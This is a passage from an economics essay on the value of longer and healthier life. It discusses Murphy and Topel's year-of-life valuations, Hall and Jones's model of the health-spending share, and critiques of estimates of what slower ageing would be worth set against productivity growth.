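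*Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (Felizzi, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model of slower ageing that uses Swiss life tables. In the most optimistic scenario, the health system saves 131,608 francs per person over forty years, while slower ageing is worth 3.2 million francs to that person, about 24 times as much. The exact figures mean little, because Felizzi works for a biotechnology company and the scenario assumes that doctors can hold a chemical marker of ageing steady from age 50 to 90 and that doing so prevents frailty. The gap is more believable, because most of the benefit of a longer life goes to the person who lives it.

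Countries may also choose to spend more on health as they get richer. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that a rich family gains little from a third car, whereas an extra year of life lets it enjoy everything else for longer. In their simplest model, lifetime well-being is life expectancy multiplied by enjoyment per year. Health care adds years and other spending adds enjoyment, and the best division between them satisfies

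health spending ÷ other spending = h ÷ c

Here h is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which enjoyment rises when other spending rises by 1%. As people get richer, c falls. If c falls from 0.25 to 0.11 while h stays at 0.05, the best share of total spending for health rises from 17% to 31%.

With more realistic assumptions, Hall and Jones found that the best share of GDP to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century. Actual spending has risen much more slowly, from about 17% of GDP in 2010 to 18% in 2024. The model describes what a country should spend, so this doesn't refute it, but spending no longer seems to be heading toward 30% on its own. Such a rise would worsen cost disease. If health care grew from 18% to 30% of the economy while its productivity rose one point a year more slowly than productivity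 elsewhere, national growth would fall by 0.12 points, enough to cancel the gain from two extra points of growth in biotechnology.

### What a year of life is worth

GDP includes what patients pay for treatment but not the years of life they gain from it. Economists value those years by looking at how much money people accept in return for small risks of death. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to do a job that raises their annual chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $5 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year. Economists call the $5 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects how people trade money against small risks, so it doesn't measure what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

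Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, turned this into a value for each year of life. For someone who neither saves nor borrows,

value of a year = full income × (1 + surplus)

Full income is earnings plus the value of free time, counted here at the hourly wage. A 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work and has another 2,000 hours free has a full income of $120,000. The surplus is the value he gets from each dollar of full income beyond the dollar itself. Murphy and Topel set it at $2.11, so a year of his life is worth $3.11 for each dollar of full income, or about $373,000.

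The surplus is the weak point because nobody can observe it. Murphy and Topel infer it from how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and from how poor they would have to be before life was no longer worth living. Plausible values for these two quantities put the value of a year of the same man's life between $169,000 and $731,000. Murphy and Topel chose theirs to match the $6.3 million value of a statistical life that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using at the time. Earlier studies had valued a year of life at $25,000 to $175,000.

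A thought experiment from the paper offers a rough check on the estimate. Men aged 30 could expect to live 11.3 years longer in 2000 than in 1900. Murphy and Topel's estimate implies that a 30-year-old man should be roughly indifferent between keeping those years and giving them up for $1 million. Many people would surely refuse the money, which suggests that the estimate is not absurdly high. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked people to choose between the century's progress in health and its progress in everything else. According to the San Francisco Fed's *More Life vs. More Goods*, they split about evenly.

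Murphy and Topel also estimated how much each decade's fall in death rates was worth, in a form that they could add to GDP.

| Yearly average per person, 2004 dollars | GDP | Value of longer life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | 6,011 | 4,987 | 10,998 |
| 1910–1920 | 7,239 | 2,754 | 9,993 |
| 1920–1930 | 7,703 | 5,513 | 13,216 |
| 1930–1940 | 7,578 | 6,062 | 13,640 |
| 1940–1950 | 13,592 | 12,314 | 25,906 |
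| 1950–1960 | 15,856 | 4,951 | 20,807 |
| 1960–1970 | 20,343 | 2,381 | 22,724 |
| 1970–1980 | 25,342 | 12,839 | 38,181 |
| 1980–1990 | 28,381 | 7,305 | 35,685 |
| 1990–2000 | 32,057 | 8,240 | 40,297 |

The 1970s look much better when longer life is counted, because deaths from heart disease and strokes fell quickly even as productivity growth slowed. Counting longer life does not do the same for the following decades. GDP per person was 26% higher in the 1990s than in the 1970s, but the total including longer life was only 6% higher. Health gains were also larger relative to GDP in most decades before 1950 than in any decade after it. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that uncounted health gains make up for the slowdown, although it leaves out improvements in the quality of life.

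The fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion to Americans alive in 2000 and their descendants, but the increase in medical spending equaled 36% of that. The share rose from 17% for the gains of the 1970s to 49% for those of the 1990s. For women over 65, the extra spending over the thirty years exceeded the value of the extra life. Not all of the gains came from medicine, since many people lived longer because they stopped smoking.

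### The value of slower ageing

The largest estimates concern treatments that would slow ageing itself. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, calculated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion. Of this, $29.7 trillion would go to people already alive and the rest to future generations. Ten extra years would be worth $367 trillion. (The review *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* treats that figure as a total over ten years, but it is the value of living ten years longer.)

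Health matters more than length of life in these estimates. At age 60, an extra year of life is worth at most $286,000 if health declines as fast as before, while an extra year of good health within the same lifespan is worth at least $537,000. Slower ageing improves both health and length of life, and each makes the other more valuable.

Curing a single disease has limited benefits because someone saved from cancer may soon die of heart disease. Slower ageing also avoids this problem. The working-paper version of *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that completely eradicating cancer would be worth $841,000 to a 60-year-old and eradicating dementia $247,000, while taking the diabetes drug metformin from age 65 would be worth $1.35 million. The general argument is sound, but the metformin figure is hard to believe. It comes from an observational study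 of diabetic men and implies that the drug prevents about two-thirds of cancers and cardiovascular disease. By comparison, semaglutide cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by only 20%.

The $37.6 trillion total doesn't match the values for individuals in the same paper. Even the lowest of those, $179,000 for a newborn, gives $58 trillion when multiplied by about 325 million Americans, nearly twice the paper's $29.7 trillion for people already alive. The reason for the difference is unclear. But the total fits Murphy and Topel's work. They valued a 10% cut in all death rates, which adds roughly a year to life expectancy, at $18.5 trillion. Replacing their $6.3 million value of a statistical life with the newer paper's $11.5 million would raise that to about $34 trillion.

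Much of the total therefore comes from the choice of $11.5 million; with the older figure, it would be about $21 trillion. The timing of the change in ageing matters even more. Scott and colleagues assume that ageing slows for everyone at once. An earlier study by Dana Goldman and colleagues, in which ageing slowed gradually, valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. After adjusting for the other main differences, Scott and colleagues still get three times as much, $21 trillion, for a similar gain, and attribute the remaining gap to timing. They also leave out the cost of the treatment.

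No one could collect these sums, since the $367 trillion for ten extra years is roughly twice the wealth of all American households. Economists derived the value of a statistical life from small risks and small payments, so it is much less reliable when applied to an extra decade of life for a whole country.

At the paper's 2% interest rate, $37.6 trillion is equivalent to about $750 billion a year, or 3.5% of American GDP in 2019. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues later estimated the value of an extra year at about 4–5% of GDP a year across a range of countries. By contrast, two extra percentage points of productivity growth in biotechnology would add 0.1 percentage points to annual national growth, and would therefore take about 35 years to raise GDP by 3.5%.

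American life expectancy rose by about 1.7 years per decade in the second half of the twentieth century. If advances in biology slowed ageing enough to add another 1.7 years per decade, the gain would be worth about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, more than half of the fall in productivity growth in the 1970s. With the lower value for a statistical life, it would be worth about 0.3 points. Neither figure subtracts the cost of treatment, but both are several times what biotechnology could plausibly add to productivity growth.

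American life expectancy rose only from 78.7 years in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024, although sequencing became far cheaper and gene editing reached patients in those years. At its earlier pace, it would have risen by more than two years. Drug overdoses and obesity explain part of the shortfall. GLP-1 drugs may help with obesity, but overdoses depend at least as much on policing, poverty and access to treatment as on biology.
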